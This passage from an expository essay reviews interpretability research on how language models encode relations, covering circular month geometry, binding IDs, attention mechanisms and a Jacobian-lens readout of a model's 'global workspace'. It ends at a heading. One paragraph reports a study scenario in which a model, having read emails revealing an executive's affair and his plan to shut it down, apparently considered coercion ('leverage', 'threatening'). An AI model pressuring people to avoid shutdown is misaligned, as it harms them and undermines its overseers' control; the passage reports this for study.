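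Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical version of this explanation. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models. The circle can survive even when they remove every sentence that names two months. They explain this by proposing that a hidden variable controls the statistics. For months, it could be the time of year, which affects how often each month appears with words such as "snow" or "beach".

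*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

A model could still use such a shape, whatever its origin. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no co-occurrence patterns to copy, yet it arranged the cities like a map. Removing the directions in its representations that encoded the coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%.

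For days of the week, the evidence is less favourable. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which the model Llama represented cyclic concepts in a circle but reasoned about them using base-10 addition.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the positions between the days on the circle have any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. If the circle were a continuous scale of time, the point halfway between two days might represent late evening or midnight. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector for the day up to halfway towards its neighbour. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction off the circle, derived from early and late times of day, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

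They also took excerpts from web pages that ended with the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven vectors together and left their arrangement much the same. Across excerpts, the vectors for one day were spread over about 0.65 of the circle's radius, but the spread fell to 0.23 after they subtracted each excerpt's average from its seven vectors.

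The arrangement was thus more stable than the position of any one vector. But the researchers could compare the seven vectors only because they had run the model seven times. The model can't compare Monday's vector with the other six while it processes a sentence that mentions only Monday.

### Water and temperature

The days all belong to one small family of concepts, but Cowley and colleagues found a partial match between two distant families, temperatures and phrases about water. They used the model gemma-2-2b-it to make vectors for 18 words or phrases about water, such as "snow", "icy water" and "steam", and for temperatures from −20 to 110 °C. Each vector was the average activation on texts expressing the concept minus the average on texts that didn't. The texts about water mentioned no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures didn't mention water.

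The comparison has four steps:

1. Give each water word a temperature, such as 1 °C for icy water, 35 °C for warm water and 100 °C for boiling water.
2. Subtract the vector for a colder word from the vector for a warmer one. Cowley and colleagues call the difference a *move*, and they used 49 of them.
3. Measure how similar each move is to every other move about water. Do the same for the matching moves between temperatures.
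4. Check whether the pairs of moves that are most similar for water are also most similar for temperatures.

Two families can match by this test without sharing any direction. Suppose the move from icy to warm water is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the move from warm to boiling water is (1, 2, 0, 0), while the matching moves between temperatures are (0, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The cosine between the two moves is 0.8 in both families. But each water move is perpendicular to the matching temperature move, so no direction stands for "warmer" in both families.

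The real vectors came fairly close to this, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two patterns at the tenth layer. Some correlation is expected even if the words are labeled arbitrarily, because two moves that share an endpoint, such as icy to warm and icy to boiling, tend to be similar. When the researchers assigned the temperatures to the water words at random, the average correlation was 0.31, and only 5% of these shuffles gave more than 0.41. The average cosine between a water move and its counterpart was just 0.07.

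The result was the same in Fahrenheit, where boiling water goes with 212 instead of 100, so it doesn't depend on particular numerals. It was also above the shuffled level at all nine layers the researchers tested.

Much of the match between the families is therefore in their arrangement. Such a match is a second-order isomorphism, though the correlation of 0.62 shows that it is only partial. The work on months suggests how it might have arisen. Temperature affects which other words people use with "boiling water" and "100 °C", so the two families could have acquired similar arrangements from the text.

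### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues repeated the test on three common English metaphors. One treats importance as size, pairing "tiny" with "negligible" and "colossal" with "momentous". Another treats argument as war, pairing "attack" with "criticise" and "surrender" with "concede". The third treats ideas as food, pairing "digest" with "comprehend". The texts used each word literally, with no phrases such as "attack her argument".

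All three metaphors passed at all four layers the researchers tested in Gemma. However, the tenth-layer result for "ideas as food" was no longer significant when they removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed a quality test.

Arrangement doesn't fully explain the metaphors, because corresponding changes, such as "tiny" to "colossal" and "negligible" to "momentous", also point slightly in the same direction. Their average cosines were low, between 0.07 and 0.25, but always higher than those of 95% of random pairings. A weak shared feature could explain part of the match.

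Professions gave the weakest result. The researchers compared medicine, law, dentistry, estate agency and teaching, using six roles in each, such as the practitioner, the recipient and the place of work. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions passed. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, but random pairings did at least as well about 15% of the time. If the ten tests were independent, chance would produce two or more passes about 9% of the time.

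Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together in the space for their method to work. Vectors from different professions are almost as similar as vectors from the same profession, so other resemblances may hide the match between roles. There are also only 720 ways to pair six roles, which makes any match harder to establish.

In the same data, the move from doctor to patient pointed in partly the same direction as the move from lawyer to client. Averaged over all the roles and professions, corresponding moves had a cosine of 0.36 at the tenth layer, and all ten pairs of professions exceeded their random thresholds. This suggests that the model could represent these roles with something more like the vector offsets that researchers found for capitals than like two matching arrangements with no direction in common. The result is relevant here because "doctor" and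 "patient" are the study's closest equivalent to a chaser and the one being chased.

The results were similar in two models with about 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B. The temperature match and the metaphors of size and war passed at every layer tested in both models. The metaphor of ideas as food passed at two of four layers in OLMo and three of four in Qwen. Only two or three pairs of professions passed.

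The temperature result relies on Celsius vectors of poor quality. If a vector really represents 35 °C, adding it to the model's activations should make the model write about that temperature. Cowley and colleagues scored such attempts from 0 to 2. Vectors for the water words averaged 1.09 to 1.70, depending on the layer, but the Celsius vectors averaged only 0.19 to 0.50. At the tenth layer, 60% of the Celsius vectors scored no more than 0.5. Removing the weakest vectors didn't change the main finding, so a few bad vectors don't fully explain it. But many of the vectors may still represent something vaguer than an exact temperature.

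Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show that the model uses the match. They suspect that the match means comparison takes little computation, because a simple operation could line up one family with the other. To confirm this, they would need to find the part of the network that performs this operation and show that it affects the model's answers.

### Could a sparse autoencoder have missed a shared feature?

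"Boiling water" and "100 °C" share none of their top twenty features in the sparse autoencoder that Cowley and colleagues used, which had about 16,000 features. The same is true of "steam" and 105 °C. This matters because a feature that both members of a pair activated, such as one for great heat, could connect them without any matching arrangement.

Some other pairs did share a general feature. Six of the seven phrases such as "cold water" and "hot water" shared a feature for temperature measurements with their matching temperatures, but that feature doesn't distinguish hot from cold. Overall, matching concepts shared barely more features than mismatched ones.

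This is good evidence against one strong, obvious feature for heat. It is weaker evidence that the model has no shared component at all, because the features that a sparse autoencoder marks as active can change when the concept hardly does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features active at the noun.

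In the middle layers of the small model that Bolik and colleagues mainly studied, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may still have had access to some of the information. They also found that the overlap between sets of active features recovered human categories, such as birds, no better than the original vectors did. This overlap was almost unrelated to people's judgements of how typical a category member is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

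A sparse autoencoder can also fail to show that one concept is more general than another. If its features formed a proper hierarchy, a feature for hens would be active only when a feature for birds was active too. In practice, the specific feature often replaces the general one, which is called *absorption*. A feature for boiling water might similarly absorb a general feature for heat, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the losses they found. Autoencoders designed to reduce absorption had similar losses.

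Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for hierarchies in models that process images. Using 500,000 images, they linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave sensible groups, but its hierarchy was mostly two levels deep.

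One design, trained to reconstruct images from a few active features as well as from many, did better. About a third of the features in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. In one example, a feature for birds covered a feature for chickens, which covered roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also covered angels, presumably because of their wings.

Absorption persisted in a milder form, which Grandien and colleagues call *soft* absorption. The general feature stayed active, but it tended to be weaker when the specific feature was stronger. Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder didn't solve this. It made general and specific features active together, but the supposedly specific ones were often no more specific than the general ones.

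Even a good hierarchy of this kind is a pattern in which features are active together across many images, not a feature that stands for "a hen is a bird". The researchers had to collect those images to see the pattern. Given a single picture of a hen, the network might activate features for both "hen" and "bird" without representing how the two are related.

### A model that compares two curves

In one case, researchers found the part of a network that uses a match between two arrangements. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so to predict a line break correctly it has to estimate the number of characters already in the current line, the line width, and whether the next word will fit.

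The vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that spans about six dimensions. The vectors for line widths lie along another curve. The two curves are poorly aligned in the residual stream, where even the best-matched vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25.

The current token's vector encodes the count, and the vector at an earlier line break encodes the width. Some attention heads transform these vectors so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, with a cosine of nearly 1. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full.

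A simplified version shows why this works for any width. Suppose the vector for a count of i lies at an angle of 6i degrees in one plane, and the vector for a width of k lies at 6k degrees in a separate, perpendicular plane. The inner product of any count with any width is then zero. Now suppose a head maps both planes onto a single plane and turns the widths back by 30 degrees. The score becomes:

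cos(6(k − i) − 30)

| Line width | Characters so far | Characters left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The attention score depends on the difference between the count and the width, not on either alone. If the network had encoded each as a single number, attention would have multiplied them, and the product would keep rising as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end. The model uses several heads with different offsets because one head alone could not distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters.

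Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model's behaviour depends on these vectors. In a prompt whose current line had 42 characters, they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations that encoded the count with its average for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line. When they deleted that part, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but not other tokens.

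This is a much stronger case than the water words, because the head responds to how two vectors are related. Neither a count of 45 nor a width of 50 is enough on its own to show that the line is nearly full. The relation also has a direction, since five characters too few is different from five too many. But it only compares two quantities, like the heights of two mountains, and one fixed rule works for every pair. No such measurement of the dog and the cat determines whether one is chasing the other.

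The same process can be described in terms of features. Ten features cover the curve of character counts, each active over its own range, and others cover the line widths. One feature might be active when the current line has 35 to 50 characters, and another when the previous line had 40 to 60. The head attends strongly when the right two features are active at the two positions. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curves as two descriptions of the same thing, though the curves make it much easier to see why one head can handle every width.

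The heads add their results to the vector at the current token, where other features become active according to how many characters remain. Later layers combine this number with the length of the word the model is about to produce. By then, a feature at a single position represents the relation that the model computed by comparing vectors at two positions.

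## How do language models keep track of relations stated in a text?

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie." can tell you what Ann loves. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that a model must record such pairings in its activations, whereas it can recall lasting facts from its weights. It can't get the pairing from the vectors it learned in training for "Ann" and "pie", because it would start from the same vectors if the text had said that Ann loves jam. The pairing also involves no quantities to compare, unlike the relation between character counts and line widths.

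### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt mainly studied LLaMA-30b, an early language model from Meta. In one of their texts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a *binding ID*, to the vector for each person and each country:

vector for a person in pair k = person + person tag k

vector for a country in pair k = country + country tag k

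Alice and France get the tags for pair 1, and Bob and Thailand get the tags for pair 2. To work out where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Two tags match if later layers treat them as belonging together, so the person tag and the country tag for a pair can be different vectors.

By averaging over many texts, the researchers estimated how the tags for pair 2 differ from the tags for pair 1. They could then swap the tags without changing the people or the countries. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text:

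| Tags swapped | Answers that agree with the text |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| The countries' tags | 0–3% |
| The people's tags | 0–1% |
| Both | 97–99% |

Swapping only one kind of tag made the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both restored the original answers, because Alice and France then both had tags for pair 2. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

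This is strong evidence that a relation among representations carries the pairing. Changing one tag relative to the other reversed the answers, while changing both together did not. Neither the vector for Alice nor the vector for France shows by itself who lives where.

The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the usual tags with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and the model still answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 33% for guessing. A tag therefore carries little or no information about living in a country. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

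### Three ways to find what Ann loves

Later studies mostly concluded that the tags record order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as common the finding that a model asked about the second box uses the fact that the box came second to find the second fruit. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that order is only one of three things a model uses. They compared three causal models that differ in what the vector at the end of the question contains just before the language model retrieves the answer.

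Suppose the text about Pete and Ann is followed by the question "What does Ann love?" On the *positional* account, the vector at the end of the question records that Ann is in the second pair. The model then retrieves the food from that pair, which is pie.

On the *lexical* account, the model copied information about Ann into the vector for "pie" when it read that word, so it can now look for the food whose vector records "Ann".

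On the *reflexive* account, the vector contains a pointer to "pie". An earlier step used Ann's name to find this pointer, and a later step follows it to the word itself.

We can see why the reflexive mechanism is useful if we ask "Who loves pie?" instead. The model reads from left to right, so its vector for "Ann" can't contain anything about the pie that comes later, and the model can't find her by looking for a person whose vector contains "pie". But the vector for "pie" can contain a pointer to Ann, which the model can follow back to her name.

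All three mechanisms give the right answer here, and an experiment with only two foods couldn't separate them. An intervention that changed the answer could change it only to the other food. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used longer lists, as in this pair of texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

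They ran the model on the second text, took the vector at the last token, and put it in the same place while the model processed the first text. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer to the first text's question:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would still be tea.

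The answer "pie" doesn't show whether the copied vector contained a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. To distinguish these, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a food that doesn't appear in the first text. A pointer to "cod" would therefore have no target there. Copying the vector at the layer just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod". Copying it one layer later did, which shows that the model could name a food outside the text. The earlier vector must therefore have contained only a pointer.

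### What happens in longer lists

Earlier studies had found that order explained the models' answers well with two or three groups of items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested up to 20 groups. In Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, the positional mechanism still controlled the answer almost alone for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle.

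The model still had some information about order. Many of its other answers came from groups near the one that the positional mechanism picked out, as if the right group's position were stored only as roughly tenth. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise, and each favoured a single group. Each group had three items, and the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for a group's first item and on the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last.

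The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = positional weight × (height at i of a bell curve centred on group P) + lexical weight (if i = L) + reflexive weight (if i = R)

P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out. They differ in the experiment, but in ordinary use they are the same group. Suppose the bell curve contributes 2.0 to the tenth group and 1.8 to the ninth and eleventh. Order alone would barely favour the right answer, but if the lexical mechanism adds 3 to the tenth group, its score becomes 5.0 and the answer is clear. (These numbers are made up.)

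The bell curve is narrow for the first groups, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end. With weights fitted to part of the data, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. A purely positional account, in which the model always picks group P, scored 0.44, and giving every group the same probability scored 0.50.

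That comparison understates how well a positional account can do. If we keep the bell curve and drop the other two mechanisms, the similarity is between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asks for. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing order to be imprecise. The formula predicts averages over 150 interventions for each combination of P, L and R, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

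The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that in Gemma-2-2b, the positional mechanism worked well at the edges of a list but much less well in the middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

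### What does the model count?

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that three language models kept track of stated relations by the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. These orders match in "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie.", where Ann is both the second person named and the subject of the second fact. To separate them, the paper used texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", where Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the vector at the end of the question was closer to the typical vector for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in 96–99% of cases across the three models.

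Zhou also calculated the average change in this vector when a question about the first fact becomes a question about the second. In a new list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding this change to the vector for the question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". Across all such changes in lists of four facts, Qwen answered with the intended food 84% of the time, Gemma 54% and Llama 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer.

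A change calculated from sentences about eating worked nearly as well on sentences about visiting cities or playing instruments, once Zhou adjusted its size. The change therefore specifies which fact to look up, but not which relation the fact is about.

In these lists of four, the name in the question explained almost none of the variation in the vector by the layers where this intervention worked best. This result needn't conflict with the lexical mechanism, which matters most in the middle of much longer lists. Zhou found that in lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for later facts were closer together, and that facts were harder to select when their vectors were close to those of other facts. This would explain why order becomes unreliable as a list grows.

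When a text states several relations about the same thing, the order of the objects isn't enough to keep track of them, and the code that Dai and colleagues found also includes an index for the relation. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, had similar codes, so the index isn't just a count and to that extent works like a relation sign.

### Does attention carry the relation or only move information?

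Attention is an obvious way for matching tags to affect the answer. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by taking the inner product of the receiving token's query vector and the other token's key vector. It turns the scores for each receiving token into weights that add up to 1. The receiving token then gets the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which the head also computes.

Suppose the question about Ann produces the query (0, 4), the key for "jam" is (1, 0) and the key for "pie" is (0, 1). The scores are 0 for "jam" and 4 for "pie", which give weights of about 0.02 and 0.98, so the last token receives information almost entirely from "pie". If the two foods swapped keys, it would receive information mostly from "jam". If the query also changed to (4, 0), it would again receive information mostly from "pie". The tag-swapping experiment showed the same pattern.

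Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare tags. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports this more directly. In texts with nine object-box pairs, it identifies one part of the query and key vectors that matches items by order and another that matches them by word.

The score is a relation between two positions because it depends on both the query and the key. The head passes on features of the selected token, as Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) stress in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, but it doesn't pass on the score. In our example, the last token receives features of pie, but the value doesn't encode the fact that pie's key matched the query.

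A relational attention head, unlike an ordinary one, passes on a relation between two tokens. It sends the results of several comparisons between them, along with a symbol that identifies the sender. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) replaced some ordinary heads with relational ones in models trained on only 10 million words. These models did better on a grammar test than comparable standard transformers, although increasing the share of relational heads gave no further benefit. Ordinary attention can evidently support relational tasks, but it may need more data to learn them.

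*Attention as Binding* (2025) proposes that ordinary attention plays a larger part in binding. It treats keys as roles, values as fillers, and attention weights as the strength of the binding between them. This account fits what happens when the model reads "pie" and copies in information about Ann. It fits less well when the model answers a question, because the tags already record the pairing and attention only uses them to find the answer. The weights last for only one step, so any information that later layers need must be in the vectors.

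In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a sentence such as "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author was saved by the lawyer" than to "The author saved the lawyer". In four older language models, the vectors for whole sentences showed the opposite pattern. Attention weights might still indicate who did what to whom.

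Denning and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, as in "The man gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The classifiers found little information about this in the models' activation vectors. But in BERT, the only model whose attention they tested, the attention weights of some heads did contain this information, even for sentence structures that the classifier hadn't been trained on.

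The negative result doesn't rule out that the vectors contain the roles, because the classifiers were linear and received the difference between two sentences' vectors. Suppose the value along one direction is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. The difference is then 0 if the giver is the same and 2 or −2 if not, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Dawlah and colleagues' probes did recover roles from individual activations. The positive result shows that some attention patterns reflect roles, but the researchers didn't alter those patterns to test whether BERT uses them.

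Networks without attention can also use binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on made-up sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping binding IDs changed the answer as predicted in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. The second network processes the whole sequence as one long vector, so any comparison has to be between parts of that vector. Li and Webb don't yet know how the network makes this comparison.

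The training data mattered more than the network's design. With a vocabulary of only five words, swaps worked just 23% of the time, presumably because the network could learn the few possible sequences without a general method.

### Is a matching tag a feature or a relation?

A tag is a feature of the item that has it. A probe could detect from the vector for "pie" alone that pie belongs to the second fact. Someone who thinks individual features carry relations could say that the model needs only "Ann is in fact 2" and "pie is in fact 2".

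Russell would have allowed this reduction. Being stated in the same fact is symmetric and, at least in these simple texts, transitive, like being simultaneous, and he thought such relations could consist in sharing a property. But the swaps show that the model pairs items by whether their tags match. Changing the tags of both Alice and France from pair 1 to pair 2 altered a feature of each but left the model's answer the same. Matching is a relation among representations, even though the individual vectors determine whether it holds.

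In the lexical mechanism, by contrast, if the vector for "pie" contains a copy of "Ann", that vector alone shows whose pie it is. The model still has to match the name in the question with this copy, but only to find a pairing that the vector already contains. Models rely more on this mechanism in the middle of a long list, so relations there depend more on individual features.

Two matching tags can't show who loves whom, because matching is symmetric. The roles are still clear with Ann and the pie, since only Ann can love. But if a dog chases a cat, the tags show only that both animals belong to the same fact, so something else has to distinguish the chaser from the chased.

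Zhou gave language models texts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank." and asked questions of the form "Whom does Alice love?" or "Who loves Bob?" The vector at the end of the question encoded both which fact to look up and which of its two people to name. Adding the average change in this vector from one kind of question to the other made Qwen name the other person in the same fact 52% of the time, Gemma 65% and Llama 34%.

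Adding a vector for the fact to a vector for the position within it described the question vectors almost as well as using a separate vector for each combination of fact and position. The position vectors were also similar across the relations tested, which were loving, trusting, helping, visiting and paying. This suggests that the model has a general feature for each position and combines it with the fact's place in the list.

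These interventions used active sentences, in which the person who loves always comes first. The feature could therefore represent "the one who loves" or only "the one named first". A passive sentence such as "Bob is loved by Alice" would distinguish the two, because Alice does the loving but is named second.

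## Does the reportable part of a language model's activity hold relations or only concepts?

Zhou's interventions changed which person a model named, so its activations must encode something about the two people's roles in the fact. But a model can't report everything it encodes. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a method for reading out the reportable part as a list of words. For a text about a dog chasing a cat, the list might be "dog, chase, cat", which would be just as accurate if the cat were chasing the dog.

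### Why a list of concepts isn't enough

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes finding out which concepts a network is using from finding out which propositions it represents. Propositions, unlike concepts such as "cat", can be true or false. He points out that finding "kill" and "humans" among a system's active concepts doesn't reveal whether it represents an instruction to kill people or an instruction to spare them.

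Adding "not" to the list would leave it ambiguous, because "not, kill, humans" might mean that the system shouldn't kill humans or that it should kill things that aren't human. Reversed roles are harder still, because no concept is missing from the list.

Chalmers also wants to know the system's *attitude* to each proposition. Believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal. Adding "goal" to the list wouldn't distinguish the two, because the list wouldn't show which of the other concepts make up the goal.

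He doesn't require propositions to have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. His broader category includes a mouse's map of its surroundings, and even a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees. A network could therefore meet his requirement using either a relation among representations or individual features, as long as it represented the dog chasing the cat differently from the cat chasing the dog.

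Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt introduced *propositional probes* in 2025 to try to read whole propositions. Dawlah and colleagues describe these probes as extending the earlier work on binding IDs by finding a subspace of the residual stream that contains information about binding. Given "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie.", concept probes would detect two people and two foods, and a propositional probe should also detect which person loves which food. But a propositional probe can use information from anywhere in the residual stream, so its success wouldn't show that the reportable part contains these pairings.

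### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain's specialised systems share a small selection of information through a common workspace, which makes it available for speech, reasoning and the control of action. The researchers looked for something similar in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, by searching for representations that a model is ready to put into words.

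Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Hernandez and colleagues had used Jacobians to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer for one relation at a time. The J-lens instead estimates how a vector affects the model's tendency to produce each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on 1,000 texts and calculate how a small change to the vector at each position would change the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones.
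2. Average these Jacobians to get a single matrix, J.
3. Multiply J by W, the matrix that the model uses to turn a final-layer vector into a score for every token. Each row of WJ is the *J-lens vector* for one token.

Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to any one of them. For "spider", this leaves a direction that tends to make the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point, whatever the text. To read an activation, the researchers rank the tokens by how strongly the activation favours them and look at the top ones. The readout is a list of words because the lens has a vector for each token but none for combinations of tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading the list has to recognise that they belong together.

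*J-space* contains every vector that can be made by adding nonnegative multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Suppose the J-lens vector for "dog" is (1, 0), the one for "cat" is (0, 1) and the one for "pet" is (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is both 2·dog + cat and dog + pet. Real J-lens vectors also outnumber the dimensions of the space, so an activation has no unique breakdown into words. An activation's J-space component is a sum of this kind, chosen by an algorithm to come close to the activation.

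The component includes an amount for each word, and these amounts could in principle indicate roles, as in the toy network that represented a dog chasing a cat as 2·dog + chasing + cat. So we can't conclude that J-space lacks relations just because its readout is a list.

### A small component with large effects

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of its activations with an equally strong rugby component, it answered "Rugby".

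They then tested whether J-space matters more for such answers than the rest of the model's activity. They made a vector for each concept by taking the model's activation after a request to talk about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Typically, 6–7% of such a vector's variance was in J-space, and J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations as a whole. When they swapped a vector's J-space component for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remaining component.

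J-space also affects answers the model has to work out. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with one for "ant" changed the answer to 6.

A single vector can take part in several lasting relations. When the researchers replaced the vector for France with the one for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. Across 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. These experiments show that J-space can supply the concept a relation applies to, but not where the relation itself is, because the researchers changed only the concept.

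*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation of how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The model might activate a general direction for Frenchness and another for capital cities, which together would give Paris without an intermediate step through France.

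Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. But when he and his colleagues repeated the test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects their questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors have a simple linear relation. Their result leaves it uncertain how often the intermediate concept is a separate step, though it doesn't refute the findings on Claude.

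### Could the list hide a structure?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether J-space represents relations. They note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not "how they are bound together". They think the model may well give the concepts roles, or combine them by something like a grammar, in ways their tool can't detect.

An example from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues shows how much a human reader has to add to the readout. The model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Just before the model began its reply, the readout included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution", which the researchers interpret as the model considering coercion. That interpretation is reasonable for someone who has read the emails, but "threatening" could equally describe what the executive was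 doing to the model, and the list doesn't distinguish the two.

In their commentary, also in the collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long suggest that the missing structure might be in a true workspace that J-space only approximates. This workspace might have separate representations for dogs, sheepdogs, "dog-as-agent" and "dog-as-patient". The last two would be conjunctive features. No token means "dog-as-agent", so the J-lens has no vector for it and might show only "dog". If Butlin and colleagues are right, the workspace could represent roles even though its readout looked like an unstructured list.

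Nanda's group found a hint that a readout can miss some contents because its vocabulary has no single token for them. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous. An English vocabulary without such tokens would have needed several words to express this. The finding is preliminary and doesn't concern roles, but it shows that items in a readout can be more complex than single English words.

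Other tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, which can state relations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues point out that these tools require far more resources and may produce statements with no basis in the activations.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, describe human conscious thought as resting on symbols and grammars, which can build the complex structures of language, mathematics and music. They see a possible parallel in the "spiky" activity of J-space, where a few words score far higher than the rest. A continuous system that imitates discrete symbols should produce such a pattern.

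This is evidence of discrete items more than of grammar, because the cut-up newspaper words in an envelope are also discrete, yet you can't tell from them who chased whom.

Another experiment in the same commentary tested a contextual relation, using sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, "river" always came last when "violin" came first. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space activity made the model worse at supplying the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. J-space may help a model use a pairing when the paired words are separated. However, it could do this just by keeping "violin" available, with the pairing itself stored elsewhere.

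### A test with doctors and lawyers

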